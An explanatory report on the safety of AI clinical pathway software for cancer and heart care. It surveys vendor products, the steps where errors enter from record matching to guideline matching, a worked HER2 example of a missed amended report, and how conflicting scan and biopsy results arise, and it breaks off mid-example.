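# The safety of AI clinical pathway software that combines pathology, radiology and patient records

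## What pathway software does in cancer and heart care

A clinical pathway is an agreed sequence of tests and treatments for a given condition, which hospitals usually derive from national guidelines. Pathway software gathers a patient's data from several departments and proposes the next step in the pathway, such as a further scan, a referral to a surgeon or a particular drug. Much of it serves cancer and heart care, where decisions draw on several specialties and treatment often cannot be undone. The idea dates from the 1970s, when people wrote the rules for decision trees by hand, according to *Current AI technologies in cancer diagnostics and treatment*. Later software used machine learning, and the newest products use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write it. Some versions also take images.

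### How doctors make the plan today

For example, a urologist orders an MRI scan and takes biopsies from a man with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. The laboratory fixes and stains the tissue, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope or, increasingly, as a scanned image on a screen. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* explains that the pathologist decides whether cancer is present and, if so, gives it a Gleason score, a grade for how abnormal the tissue looks. Specialists then meet to discuss the report and decide whether to offer treatment or active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer to delay or avoid surgery and radiation.

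By that point the facts about this one man sit in several computer systems, each of which the hospital bought for a different department.

| Department | What it produces | Where the data usually sit |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | CT, MRI and other scans; a written report | Images in the image archive (PACS); reports in the radiology information system |
| Pathology | Glass or scanned slides; a report with diagnosis and grade | The pathology laboratory's own system and slide store |
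| Clinical and genetic laboratories | Blood values, tumor mutations | The laboratory information system, with some outside results as scanned documents |
| Cardiology | Heart ultrasound (echocardiogram), heart tracings, catheter studies | A cardiology image archive and reporting system |
| Clinics and wards | Notes, letters, medication lists | The electronic health record |

The electronic record also holds copies of most reports, usually as text without the images. Henkel, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Initial experience with AI Pathway Companion*, wrote that having information scattered across systems is one of the things that make decisions hard for urologists who treat cancer.

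At a tumor board, the surgeon, oncologists, radiologist, pathologist and others meet to plan a patient's treatment. Somebody prepares each case beforehand. At the meeting, the radiologist shows the scans, the pathologist presents the tissue, and the group agrees on the stage of the disease and a recommendation, which the treating doctor takes back to the patient. University Hospital Basel discusses 15 to 20 prostate patients a week at about five minutes each, according to Siemens Healthineers' *Clinical Decision Support for Prostate Cancer Care*. Some centers have added other layers of decision support. *Pyramidal Decision Support Framework Leverages Subspecialty Expertise across Enterprise* describes four layers at City of Hope, a US cancer center: pathway software at the base, then one-to-one consultations with faculty, then 13 regular tumor boards, and a separate conference for the most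 complex cases.

Tumour boards also make mistakes. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) puts the share of mistaken final decisions at 4 to 47 percent. That range is too wide to use as an error rate, but it is reason enough not to assume that a board's decision is correct.

The equivalent meeting in heart care is the heart team, made up mainly of cardiologists and heart surgeons. A typical case is severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The team considers whether surgeons should replace the valve in an open operation, a cardiologist should place a new one through a catheter, or the patient should wait. It weighs the echocardiogram, a CT scan, the state of the coronary arteries and the patient's frailty.

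Patients reach the two meetings by different routes, so the products differ. A biopsy that shows cancer generally leads to a referral. A narrowed valve may appear only as a line in an ultrasound report, and the patient gets to the heart team if the doctor who ordered the scan reads that line and acts on it. Reaching the heart team is hard enough that a trial listed by MedPath counts a clinic visit with any one of its members as an outcome.

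### Assembling, interpreting, recommending

Vendors sell three functions together that a buyer should distinguish. The first is assembling the case, which means finding the relevant documents and arranging them in a timeline or short summary. The second is interpreting an image or slide to produce a new finding. For instance, Medical Device Network reported that software from Siemens Healthineers marks and measures abnormalities on a chest CT and files the results in the image archive. The third is recommending, which means proposing what to do based on the collected findings.

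The risk rises as the software goes from assembling information to recommending care, partly because errors become harder to check. A doctor who doubts a line in a summary can open the original report. If the doubt is about a computed tumor grade, a pathologist has to look at the slide. To check a recommendation, a doctor has to work through the facts, the guideline and the patient's other illnesses again, which is the work the hospital bought the software to reduce.

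A recommendation is also the step closest to treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026) reports that a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist and a surgeon argued at a conference this year that staff can audit and correct an automated process, but nobody can undo a delivered dose of radiation or the consequences of a decision not to operate. No AI tool is yet approved to determine a lung cancer patient's treatment.

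Assembling a patient's records can still cause harm. A summary that omits a positive biopsy can hurt a patient as badly as a poor recommendation can, and any recommendation based on that summary will not account for the biopsy.

### Three designs

The oldest design applies guideline rules to structured data, meaning values in fixed fields rather than in sentences. Developers turn the guideline into a tree of questions. If a prostate tumor is small, confined to the gland and of the lowest grade, and the PSA is under 10, the patient falls into a low-risk group for which guidelines favor active surveillance. A different answer to any question leads down a different branch. ClinPath, the Elsevier software that City of Hope uses, contains such pathways for 29 diseases. The great strength of this approach is that a doctor can trace every step from input to proposal. Its weakness is that the software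 cannot continue past a field that nobody filled in. Siemens Healthineers uses language processing to extract values from written reports, but acknowledges that this cannot capture everything and asks hospitals to enter clinical data in standard form from the start.

A second design trains a model on past patients to make a prediction about the next one, and its usefulness depends on what it predicts. The model in *A machine learning algorithm for automatic tumour board recommendations in prostate cancer* predicts what a tumor board would recommend, so at best it reproduces the decisions of the boards it learned from, including their habits. Other models predict how the disease will progress, but this prognostic information does not settle which treatment to choose. For that, a doctor needs a predictive marker, which shows which patients do better on drug A than on drug B. The oncologist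 Mihaela Aldea told the lung cancer conference that the ideal proof is a randomized trial in which the treatment's benefit varies with the marker. Her example was software that measures a protein called TROP2 on tumor slides. Patients whose slides it classed as positive did better on a newer drug than on standard chemotherapy, though nobody has yet published a prospective validation. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that she also warned that a patient has to resemble the population on which the developers built the test.

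A related approach retrieves similar past patients and shows what happened to them. The University of Michigan's *AI-powered “smart patient retrieval” could transform tumor board decision-making* presents the case for it made by Joyce Yan-Ran Wang and her co-authors. They think it could help most with rare cancers, where even experienced specialists have seen only a few comparable cases. They acknowledge that the outcomes reflect treatments doctors chose rather than treatments assigned in a controlled experiment.

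The newest design uses agents, which are LLMs that can call tools, search records and take several steps towards a task. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* describes several agents managed by a coordinating program. One puts the patient's history in date order, others handle the scans and slides, another works out the cancer's stage from the standard staging manual, and another consults US cancer guidelines to suggest treatment. More agents look for clinical trials and write the report for the board. Such a system can use free-text letters that a rule tree can't process. But the steps it takes from record to proposal aren't fixed in advance, so a reviewer depends on links to the source documents, which Microsoft says its system provides.

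Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have built a "virtual tumor board" in which AI "oncologists", each trained on part of the cancer literature, give assessments alongside human oncologists. AACR's *Eye on AI* reports that the system's developer, Tae Hyun Hwang, cannot say when it might reach patients.

### What is on sale and what is still research

Roche sells navify Clinical Hub, which mainly assembles patient information for tumor boards. According to Roche's *navify Clinical Hub*, the software pulls data from the electronic record into one workspace, writes an editable AI summary, answers questions about the record with links to the source, and shows guidelines and trials that may suit the patient. Roche adds that some features are still in development or unavailable in some markets.

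NYU Langone Health in New York and Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed Solavia Decision Suite together, and it went live at NYU Langone on June 30, 2026. It runs inside the electronic record and shows oncologists evidence, guidelines, tumor markers and treatment options for each patient. NYU Langone now offers it to other hospitals. The launch announcement describes expected gains in consistency but includes no measured results.

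Solavia exists because Philips discontinued an earlier product. Philips had launched oncology pathways with content from Dana-Farber (Philips, 2019), and both Dana-Farber and NYU Langone used them. Philips then "decided to sunset their oncology business", NYU Langone's digital chief Nader Mherabi told Healthcare Dive, so the two hospitals had to find a new vendor or build their own pathways. The extent of the withdrawal is unclear, because Philips still advertises tumor board software on its Slovenian website. A hospital that relies on a vendor's pathways for cancer decisions can lose them for reasons unrelated to medicine.

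It is also unclear whether hospitals can still buy Siemens Healthineers' AI-Pathway Companion. Siemens Healthineers (2020) announced European clearance for the prostate cancer version, and Basel put it into routine use. It combines language processing to fill the fields, guideline matching to list the options, and statistical charts to forecast the course of the disease. Siemens Healthineers' *AI-Pathway Companion* still lists licence terms, including terms for content from the American College of Cardiology, but these do not establish that the product is on sale today.

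In heart care the main commercial example is Tempus Next, from the US company Tempus, which searches records for patients whose care has fallen behind the guidelines. For valve disease, according to Tempus (2024), the software exchanges data with the electronic record, identifies a candidate, and sends the relevant guideline and possible next steps to the inbox of whoever last referred that patient for an echocardiogram. It also screens for aortic aneurysms using doctors' reports of ultrasound and CT scans. Tempus' *AI-enabled cardiology solutions* claims more than 150 US hospitals and 60,000 patients screened a month. A sister product, Tempus Next Pathways, sends similar notices to cancer doctors.

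Microsoft's healthcare agent orchestrator, by contrast, is a research tool. Developers can get it through Microsoft's catalog, with a disclaimer that it is "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is". Oxford University's oncology department has used the same line of technology to build three agents that summarize charts, determine cancer stage and draft plans for a tumor board to review. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* announced a pilot at Oxford's hospitals for early 2026.

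Mayo Clinic Platform has launched a chatbot that helps clinicians with diagnosis and care decisions in more than 35 specialties, Vaidya and Hughes (2026) reported in November in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*. In June, the US research agency ARPA-H chose teams to spend three years building an autonomous agent for heart patients, according to Shroff (2026) in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*. The agent would provide specialty care around the clock, a much larger role than advising a heart team.

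### The case for adoption

Supporters first argue that pathway software saves preparation time. Microsoft cites a study in which clinicians spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours per patient reviewing images, slides, notes and genetic data. Roche advertises a 30 percent cut in preparation time and a 40 to 50 percent cut in the time needed to summarize a case. The 30 percent figure comes from a 2020 journal article, which predates LLM summaries of this kind, and the 40 to 50 percent figure comes from an internal Roche white paper.

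The time the software can save also depends on the hospital. A Basel urologist put preparation at 5 to 12 minutes per patient, so a weekly list of 15 to 20 patients takes his department four hours at most. At the rate Microsoft cites, the same list would take more than twenty hours. The two figures may not cover the same people's time, and a hospital should measure its own preparation time before relying on either. Another argument for the software is that no urologist reads all the new research. The European prostate cancer guideline changes every spring and often again in autumn, and one of its panel's leaders counted 4,500 new publications in a single year.

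The case for software that finds missed patients is strongest in heart care. Severe aortic stenosis kills if it goes untreated for too long, and in UCSF's *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease* (2025), the cardiologist Sammy Elmariah calls its under-treatment a widespread problem. US guidelines recommend a repeat echocardiogram within 6 to 12 months for patients who have severe stenosis without symptoms, but in the study covered by AuntMinnie's *ASE*, only 30.8 percent got one when the report carried no reminder. Tempus says its software found 388 patients at one hospital who had valve disease and no treatment plan, and that 100 of them went on to the valve center. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have gone there anyway. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports that a randomized trial at 35 hospitals has since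 found that alerts of this type improve timely evaluation and treatment.

Access to specialists is also unequal. Microsoft states that fewer than 1 percent of cancer patients get the personalized plan a top center's tumor board produces, but gives no source for the figure. Other sources support the broader point that access is limited. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan describe boards as absent or inconsistent in many routine hospitals, and the developers of the prostate cancer model say that the administrative burden confines boards to high-volume centers. In heart care, *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* describes persistent gaps in valve treatment by sex, race, income and place. Tempus points to a study in which the average wait between ultrasound and follow-up fell from 120 to 64 days for Black patients and from 57 to 36 for white patients, which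 narrowed the gap from 63 days to 28. The company uses that result to market its cancer product, although the study concerned heart valves.

Helge Seifert, who heads urology at Basel, expects pathway software to be most valuable in outlying hospitals and small institutions with many cases. He may well be right that they need it, but they also have the fewest specialists to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

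## How a recommendation is built, and where errors enter

Pathway software turns a patient's records into a recommendation in about eight steps. It matches records to the patient, retrieves documents, extracts facts from them, puts events in time order, interprets images, combines the findings, matches them to a guideline and writes the output. Products divide this work differently, and some don't handle images. But each step uses the output of earlier steps, so an early mistake usually carries through to the recommendation.

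Small error rates add up over a chain this long. If each of the eight steps were right 99 percent of the time and nobody caught any mistakes, about 92 percent of cases would be free of errors (0.99 to the eighth power). At 95 percent per step, about 66 percent would be. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because real errors tend to cluster in the same difficult records and many make no difference to treatment.

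### Finding the patient and the documents

A hospital gives each patient a number, but other hospitals and outside laboratories use their own numbers, and the United States has no national patient identifier. Matching software therefore compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers. It assigns a weight to each detail that agrees and links the records if the total passes a threshold. It can mistakenly join two people's records or leave one person's records in separate files.

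The second error, failing to link records that belong to the same patient, is far more common. In *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested two methods on 30,000 hand-reviewed pairs of records from an Indiana health exchange. A conventional method found 63.7 percent of the true matches, while a method that also consulted outside sources, such as credit and government records, found 93.5 percent. More than 99.9 percent of the matches each method declared were correct. For example, if a woman marries, changes her surname and moves, her old biopsy may stay under her old name, and the pathway software will not include it when making a recommendation.

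Retrieval comes next, because a long record may not fit into what an LLM can read at once. Some systems give the model as many of the most recent notes as will fit. Others search for passages whose meaning resembles the question. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes. The best of nine models recovered 78 percent of the facts in the reference answers. Scores fell when an answer drew on several visits, and when models that read only the recent notes needed information from much earlier in the record.

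In one case, a model working from recent notes had to find the latest bone marrow biopsy of a patient with a history of myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. It contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed. With search by meaning, the same model found the report, which showed a normal result and made a relapse less likely. The scoring was somewhat harsh because many such questions have more than one valid answer, but omissions remained even when the researchers accepted the alternatives.

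### Turning documents into facts

At the extraction step, an LLM reads a report and fills in a form with details such as the tumor's size and grade. Accuracy varies by field. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran an open model on pathology reports from a hospital in Taiwan. The model read estrogen and progesterone receptor results for breast tumors correctly 98.7 percent of the time. It correctly identified whether cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in more than 93 percent of cases. The researchers warn that a flat list of fields often loses clinically important context.

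LLMs can also misread negation. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and Zhang, 2026) compared LLMs with human experts on 49 ultrasound reports for endometriosis. The best model got 86 percent of fields right and beat the experts on dates and measurements, but the experts did better on negation and clinical terms. A model with that weakness could read "no spread to the nodes" and record spread. Better instructions barely helped. Some reports also don't fit the form being filled in. In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025), one report described more than one specimen, so a field could have more than one right answer. The researchers also suspected that scanning errors had caused problems in 23 of 4,233 extracted values.

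The software then has to put events in order. This is hard because one document can carry separate dates for when the surgeon took the sample, the pathologist signed the report, someone amended it and a clerk uploaded the scan. Reviewers for *CliniCIRCA* (2026) checked timelines that an LLM had built from 52 mental health notes and found at least one timing error in 50 of them. In 175 of the 608 errors, the LLM had assigned a date tied to the admission to standing or older facts, mostly drugs the patient took before admission. A second LLM that checked the timelines missed 169 of those 175. Cancer notes differ from psychiatric notes, but they also mix old and new treatments, and the order of those treatments decides which drug comes next.

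Image models learn from scans or slides that specialists have labeled, and they return a finding, a grade or a measurement. The labels can be wrong. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a review of 116 studies in which a second pathologist disagreed with the first report in a median of 18.3 percent of cases, and seriously in 5.9 percent. It also describes an audit of 4,192 prostate biopsies in which reviewers changed 22 benign readings to cancer. Small tumor areas and rare appearances were among the reasons for the errors found in the audit. A model trained on the original readings would have learned from 22 cancers labeled benign, and might well call other small tumors benign too.

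### From facts to a proposal

The software combines all the extracted facts into one description of the patient, and it has to keep history, current events and plans apart. As *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) explains, the structured tables in a record typically cover the current hospital stay, while the notes also contain past illnesses and future plans. If the software counts a planned drug that the patient never received, it will place her one treatment further along than she is.

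Poor communication can also keep doctors from bringing findings together, even when one of them has seen the connection. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a radiologist who suspected that a brain lesion had spread from a patient's breast cancer. The report went to the ear, nose and throat surgeon who had ordered the scan, and the surgeon assumed that the cancer team already knew. When the patient had the same scan a year later, the lesion had grown.

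Guideline matching looks for the guideline branch that fits the combined description. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Oncology Workflow Automation*, for example, describes a product that maps chart data onto the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers, and flags missing tests. The most obvious source of error is an outdated guideline. The NCCN reviews its guidelines at least once a year, but others are updated less often. *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* notes that Germany's lung cancer guideline had no new version between February 2018 and December 2022, though treatment changed enormously in that time. Two current guidelines can still recommend different drugs, because one panel accepts early trial results and another waits for survival data.

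A hospital can at least look up which guideline version a rule tree uses and replace it. An LLM learns old and new advice together from its training text, and nobody can simply delete the old advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2024 European urology guideline's advice to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan as an example of stale knowledge. It adds that a model may support superseded advice with evidence that was good at the time, which makes the advice harder to doubt.

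A hospital should insist that the model be given the current guideline, but this is only a partial remedy. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could give a current recommendation when supplied with the old recommendation and the new evidence, the old recommendation alone, or neither, and found systematic failures. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a model given an updated text may still rely on what it learned in training, or may follow the text too readily when it is flawed.

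Finally, an LLM writes up the result, often with links to the sources. Shortening a sentence can change its meaning, for example from "suspicious for a liver metastasis" to "liver metastasis". Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tested the agent that writes patient histories in Microsoft's orchestrator on the records of 71 cancer patients. They describe errors including events placed at the wrong time, facts combined without support, and omissions. Stray or hostile text in a document can also alter the output.

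### Errors that are already in the record

Even software that made no mistakes of its own would have to work from hospital records, which contain many errors, some of them from duplicate files. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) puts duplicates at 5 to 10 percent of hospital electronic records and attributes up to 92 percent of them to human error at registration.

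A bigger problem is that clinicians often start today's note by pasting in yesterday's. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined more than 104 million notes from one US health system and found that 50.1 percent of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33 percent in 2015 to 54 percent in 2020. They warn that a mistake can spread through so many copies that nobody can correct it. Software that treats repetition as support may also rank an old error repeated in ten notes above a correction that appears once.

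In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) compared copied text in 173 intensive care notes with drug charts, orders and imaging reports. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86 percent of the notes. Most were omissions, and 11 percent were statements that were no longer true. The study covered one unit and used one reviewer. Intensive care patients' conditions change by the hour, so an oncology clinic would probably have a lower error rate. Even a rate several times lower would be a serious problem for software that uses notes without checking them.

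Many decision support rules depend on the problem list, where doctors keep a patient's diagnoses in coded form, but the list is often incomplete. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* compared the list with a full chart review for emergency patients with heart failure. Among the ten most common conditions, the list captured between 28.6 percent of cases (obesity) and 80.8 percent. It captured only 57.1 percent of cases of cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, and a heart team would want to know about a stroke before recommending valve surgery. False entries were much rarer, but patients who read their own notes have found cancer and diabetes recorded by mistake, according to *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*.

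Errors can also enter when records are missing. *Like a Complete Unknown*, an audit of 97 referrals to a Canadian clinic for cancers of unknown origin, found that only 55 percent contained all the key investigations. In some of the others, no doctor had done the tests. Neither software nor people can easily tell whether a test was never done or its result is missing from the record. *Demonstrating trends for early colorectal cancer incidence*, a review of patient charts in Ohio, could not compare patients on one tumor marker because it was unclear whether the laboratory had skipped the test or the scanned documents lacked the result.

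Amendments are less common, but they matter more for treatment. *The physician factor and anatomical site* covers 8,846 lymph node specimens. Pathologists added an addendum or a formal consultation to 869 of them, which changed the diagnosis in 166 cases, or about 2 percent of specimens. Most of the changes made a general diagnosis more specific, for example from non-small cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma, which can decide the choice of drug. The first version stays in the record as a superseded report, meaning one that a later amendment or newer test has replaced, and doctors may never hear about the change. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites a study in which laboratories corrected 0.01 percent of results but documented informing the responsible people in 58 percent of cases.

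### One HER2 result through the chain

One routine breast cancer test often gives a provisional first result. The laboratory stains the tumor for HER2, a protein that some breast tumors carry in excess, and scores the result from 0 to 3+. A score of 3+ is positive, and the patient can have drugs that target HER2, such as trastuzumab. A score of 2+ is equivocal, so the laboratory runs a second test, FISH, which counts copies of the HER2 gene.

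Equivocal HER2 results are common. *HER2 double-equivocal breast cancer in Chinese patients* reports that 31.8 percent of 5,685 tumors scored 2+ (equivocal), and that FISH was positive in 13.7 percent of those tested. *Clinicopathological Characteristics of Breast Cancer Patients with Equivocal Immunohistochemistry* reports positive FISH in 27.4 percent of 369 women. The studies differ in their patients and test criteria, but at either rate, a hospital that treats equivocal results as negative will regularly deny women a drug they should have.

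Suppose a woman has a biopsy and the pathologist reports HER2 as equivocal, with FISH to follow. Ten days later the pathologist issues an amended report with a positive FISH result. The software retrieves only the first report. Its form has a yes-or-no field for "HER2-positive", and it enters "no".

| Step | What happens | Could this step have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Every record belongs to the right woman | No |
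| Retrieval | The software fetches the first report and misses the amendment | Yes, by fetching every version filed under the specimen number |
| Extraction | "Equivocal" becomes "no" | Yes, by keeping "equivocal" as a separate value |
| Time order | The only HER2 result gets its correct date | Only with both reports |
| Images | The software measures the tumor correctly | No |
| Combining | Size, nodes and receptors form a consistent picture | No, because nothing contradicts the "no" |
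| Guideline | The software correctly follows the HER2-negative branch | Yes, if it had received "equivocal" |
| Output | The summary matches the first report and links to it | Partly, by showing the report's date and the pending test |

The patient gets a plan without HER2-targeted treatment. Every step after extraction was correct given that one entry, so the guideline step would pass if tested alone.

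The guideline step offers the best protection because it could have stopped the error without the amended report. An equivocal result calls for another test, so the software should defer, which means withholding a recommendation and referring the question to a person. That person would look for the FISH result and find it. But this only works if the extraction step records the result as equivocal, which it couldn't do here because the form was designed with only two boxes, neither of them for equivocal results.

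Retrieval needs its own safeguard, and a simple date rule may not be enough. The system in *Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Treatment* merges a patient's pathology reports by date and reads the section closest to the day of surgery. This is a sensible way to find the main report, but it could miss an amendment that arrives weeks later.

If the software runs before a report is amended, it will miss the amendment, and even a careful summary can be wrong within days. In *Impact of Modified 2013 ASCO/CAP Guidelines on HER2 Testing in Breast Cancer*, patients who needed repeat tests waited up to five weeks for a definite HER2 status. The software should run again whenever a new or amended report arrives, and tell the doctor if the proposal changes. A pathologist at the tumor board might also catch the error if she opens the laboratory's own system instead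 of presenting from the software's summary.

### Why the output looks right

The doctor in this case reads a clear paragraph that gives the tumor's size, its grade and "HER2-positive: no", with a link to a genuine report about the right patient. A busy doctor who opens the report will see the same HER2 result and may check no further. The citation shows where the statement came from, but not whether a later report replaced it. To know that, the doctor needs each fact's provenance (its document, date and author) and a warning if a newer version exists.

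The software can also link to a real document and quote it accurately but misapply what it says. It may put a result from the left breast in a sentence about the right one, or cite a scan from before chemotherapy as evidence of how the tumor looks now. Fluent writing makes this worse because an LLM states a doubtful extraction as confidently as a certain one, whereas a human assistant who couldn't read a scanned page would probably leave a question mark.

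Omissions are even harder to spot. Cahoon and colleagues checked a sample of answers and found that 99.2 percent of the stated facts were faithful to the patient's record, so a doctor who verified each sentence would have found almost nothing wrong. The problem was missing information. The researchers argue that omissions may be more dangerous than invented facts, because a reader can discover an omission only by going through the chart.

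### Patients missing from the training data

Errors affect some patients more than others, starting with the first step, record matching. Barboi and colleagues report that people from ethnic minorities, particularly those whose names don't follow Western conventions, have more missed and incorrect matches. In their own tests, the software found 70 to 97 percent of true matches, depending on the age group and database. The low scores came mainly from databases with incomplete or conflicting entries, so better registration might help as much as a better algorithm.

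Software may also lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. The model that Chow and colleagues tested got 92 percent of fields right on reports from the hospital in Taiwan, but 77.5 percent on a US collection from many institutions. Much of the gap came from older reports that lacked some of the information, and accuracy rose to 88 percent when the missing fields were excluded. Although the difference comes from reporting styles, patients at the new hospital would still get worse service.

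At the guideline step, a model trained mostly on US medical text may apply US thresholds or suggest drugs that the local health system doesn't supply. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* raises the concern that a model may be less able to correct outdated advice for cancers, languages and regions that seldom appear in its training text, because it has seen fewer guideline changes for them. A patient with a rare cancer in a small country could be underrepresented in all three ways.

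Before relying on a vendor's average, a hospital should look for such gaps by comparing error rates between groups of its own patients. But it may lack the data to do so. In the Indiana exchange that Barboi and colleagues studied, race was missing from 62 percent of records and ethnicity from 84 percent.

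## When the sources disagree

In the HER2 case, the software failed because it retrieved only one of two reports. If it had retrieved both, it would have had to handle a source conflict, meaning two items in a patient's data that cannot both be right or that point to different next steps. Software with no explicit way of handling a conflict will still do something, such as use whichever report it found first.

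### Why two results can conflict

Suppose a woman's chart contains a HER2-negative result from March and a HER2-positive one from June. The June document may be an amendment that replaces the March result, or it may belong to another patient. The March biopsy may have sampled a part of the tumor with little HER2, or two pathologists may have scored the same slide differently. Both results may also be correct, if the June sample came from a liver metastasis whose HER2 status differs from that of the breast tumor.

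| Cause | Example | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded report | A FISH result replaces an equivocal one | Use the newer version, keep the older one visible, and redo anything that relied on it |
| Wrong patient or wrong site | A clerk files a left-breast report under the right breast | Set the document aside and check the patient and the side with the department that issued it |
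| Sampling or measurement error | A biopsy needle misses the tumor | Repeat the test or use a different one |
| Difference of interpretation | Two radiologists grade one mammogram differently | Have another specialist read the same images |
| Real biological difference | A metastasis has different receptors from the primary tumor | Keep both results with their sites and dates, and decide which one matters for this treatment |

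Always using the newest result is right when a report has been superseded. It is dangerous if the newest result belongs to another patient, and it discards useful information if the two samples came from different tumors.

Details about where each report came from often help explain why two reports disagree. Two reports with the same specimen number describe the same tissue, so a difference between tumors cannot explain the conflict. If the specimen numbers and body sites differ, the tumors may differ too. A birth date that doesn't match the rest of the chart suggests a misfiled document. But if the extraction step keeps only "HER2: negative" and "HER2: positive", neither the software nor the doctor reading its summary can distinguish these cases.

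Grannis and colleagues found that record matching rarely joins two different people, so wrong-patient conflicts from that source should be unusual, though another patient's report can still be misfiled in a correctly matched chart. Specialists disagree far more often. Radiologists grade breast findings on a scale called BI-RADS, from clearly benign to highly suspicious. *Radiologic–Pathologic Discordance After Image-Guided Breast Biopsy* (Yincharoen, Sharma and Tawanwongsri, 2026) puts agreement between readers at a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.7, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is lower in the middle of the scale, where the radiologist chooses between a follow-up scan and a biopsy.

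A needle biopsy removes only part of a lesion, so the sources can disagree even when everyone reads them correctly. Elsharkawy, Vestring and Raatschen (2020), in *A ten-year, single-center experience*, reviewed 2,029 breast biopsies, of which 91 showed a borderline lesion that might be harmful. Surgeons removed 72 of these lesions, and the surgical specimen matched the biopsy in 83.3 percent of those cases.

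### How often scans and biopsies disagree

Breast care has the most useful published rates of disagreement because breast doctors routinely compare the scan with the biopsy. They worry most about a "discordant benign" result, in which the scan looks suspicious but the biopsy shows benign tissue that doesn't explain why.

Yincharoen and colleagues reviewed 23 studies. In those that checked every biopsy, between 1.2 and 5.3 percent were discordant benign, meaning that the pathology was benign but the imaging suggested cancer. A hospital that does 1,000 breast biopsies a year should expect roughly 12 to 53 such conflicts. Other studies counted only benign biopsies, or only patients who went on to surgery, and reported rates of up to 19.2 percent. A vendor or hospital that quotes a discordance rate should say what the rate is a percentage of.

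Studies commonly found cancer in 20 to 40 percent of these patients when doctors took more tissue. The full range was 0 to 100 percent, but the extremes came from small or highly selected groups. Even 20 to 40 percent may be too high, since many studies followed up only the lesions that worried doctors most. But short follow-up will have missed some cancers. The review describes the studies as too different to combine into one estimate.

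Software can look for this conflict directly. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, Esmerer, Nazlı and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 766 pairs of radiology and pathology reports from a Turkish hospital. All three exceeded 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers call their estimates unstable. Only 13 pairs were truly discordant, or 59 counting borderline lesions. Excluding borderline lesions, a program that called every pair concordant would be right about 98 percent of the time. The models also received the BI-RADS and pathology categories that the expert panel's labeling rules used, so they may largely have relearned those rules.

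The rules themselves may be the more useful product. A simple rule can flag a benign biopsy paired with a scan in the top BI-RADS category without training, but the scan and biopsy categories must be correctly extracted and matched to the same lesion.

### A suspicious scan and a benign biopsy

Take 1,000 women whose scans each indicate a 95 percent probability of cancer, roughly where the top BI-RADS category begins. On average, 950 have cancer and 50 do not. Assume that a needle biopsy misses 3 percent of cancers and never gives a false positive. Among the 950 women with cancer, 28.5 will get a benign result, and so will all 50 women without cancer. That makes 78.5 benign results, of which 28.5 are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

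P(cancer given a benign biopsy) = (0.95 × 0.03) / (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.0285 / 0.0785 ≈ 0.36

A woman in this position still has about a 36 percent chance of cancer. Doctors therefore biopsy such patients again, often with a larger vacuum-assisted needle, or remove the lesion surgically. A second benign biopsy would reduce the probability to under 2 percent if the two biopsies erred independently, but the errors may not be independent, because the same lesion may be hard to hit both times.

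The answer depends heavily on the assumed miss rate. Yincharoen and colleagues give a range of 1 to 3 percent for needle biopsies, and at 1 percent the woman's probability of cancer falls to 16 percent. They also warn that the miss rate may be higher in very suspicious lesions. *Discrepancies between radiological and histological findings* supports that concern: about half of the lesions in the top BI-RADS category with a benign first biopsy proved malignant. With a 95 percent starting probability, that would imply a miss rate of just over 5 percent. Each hospital's miss rate depends on its equipment and staff, so software that applies Bayes' rule needs local data.

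Suppose the software has two models. One reads the scan and gives a cancer score of 0.95. The other reads the biopsy slide and gives 0.03. A simple way to combine the scores is to average them, which gives 0.49.

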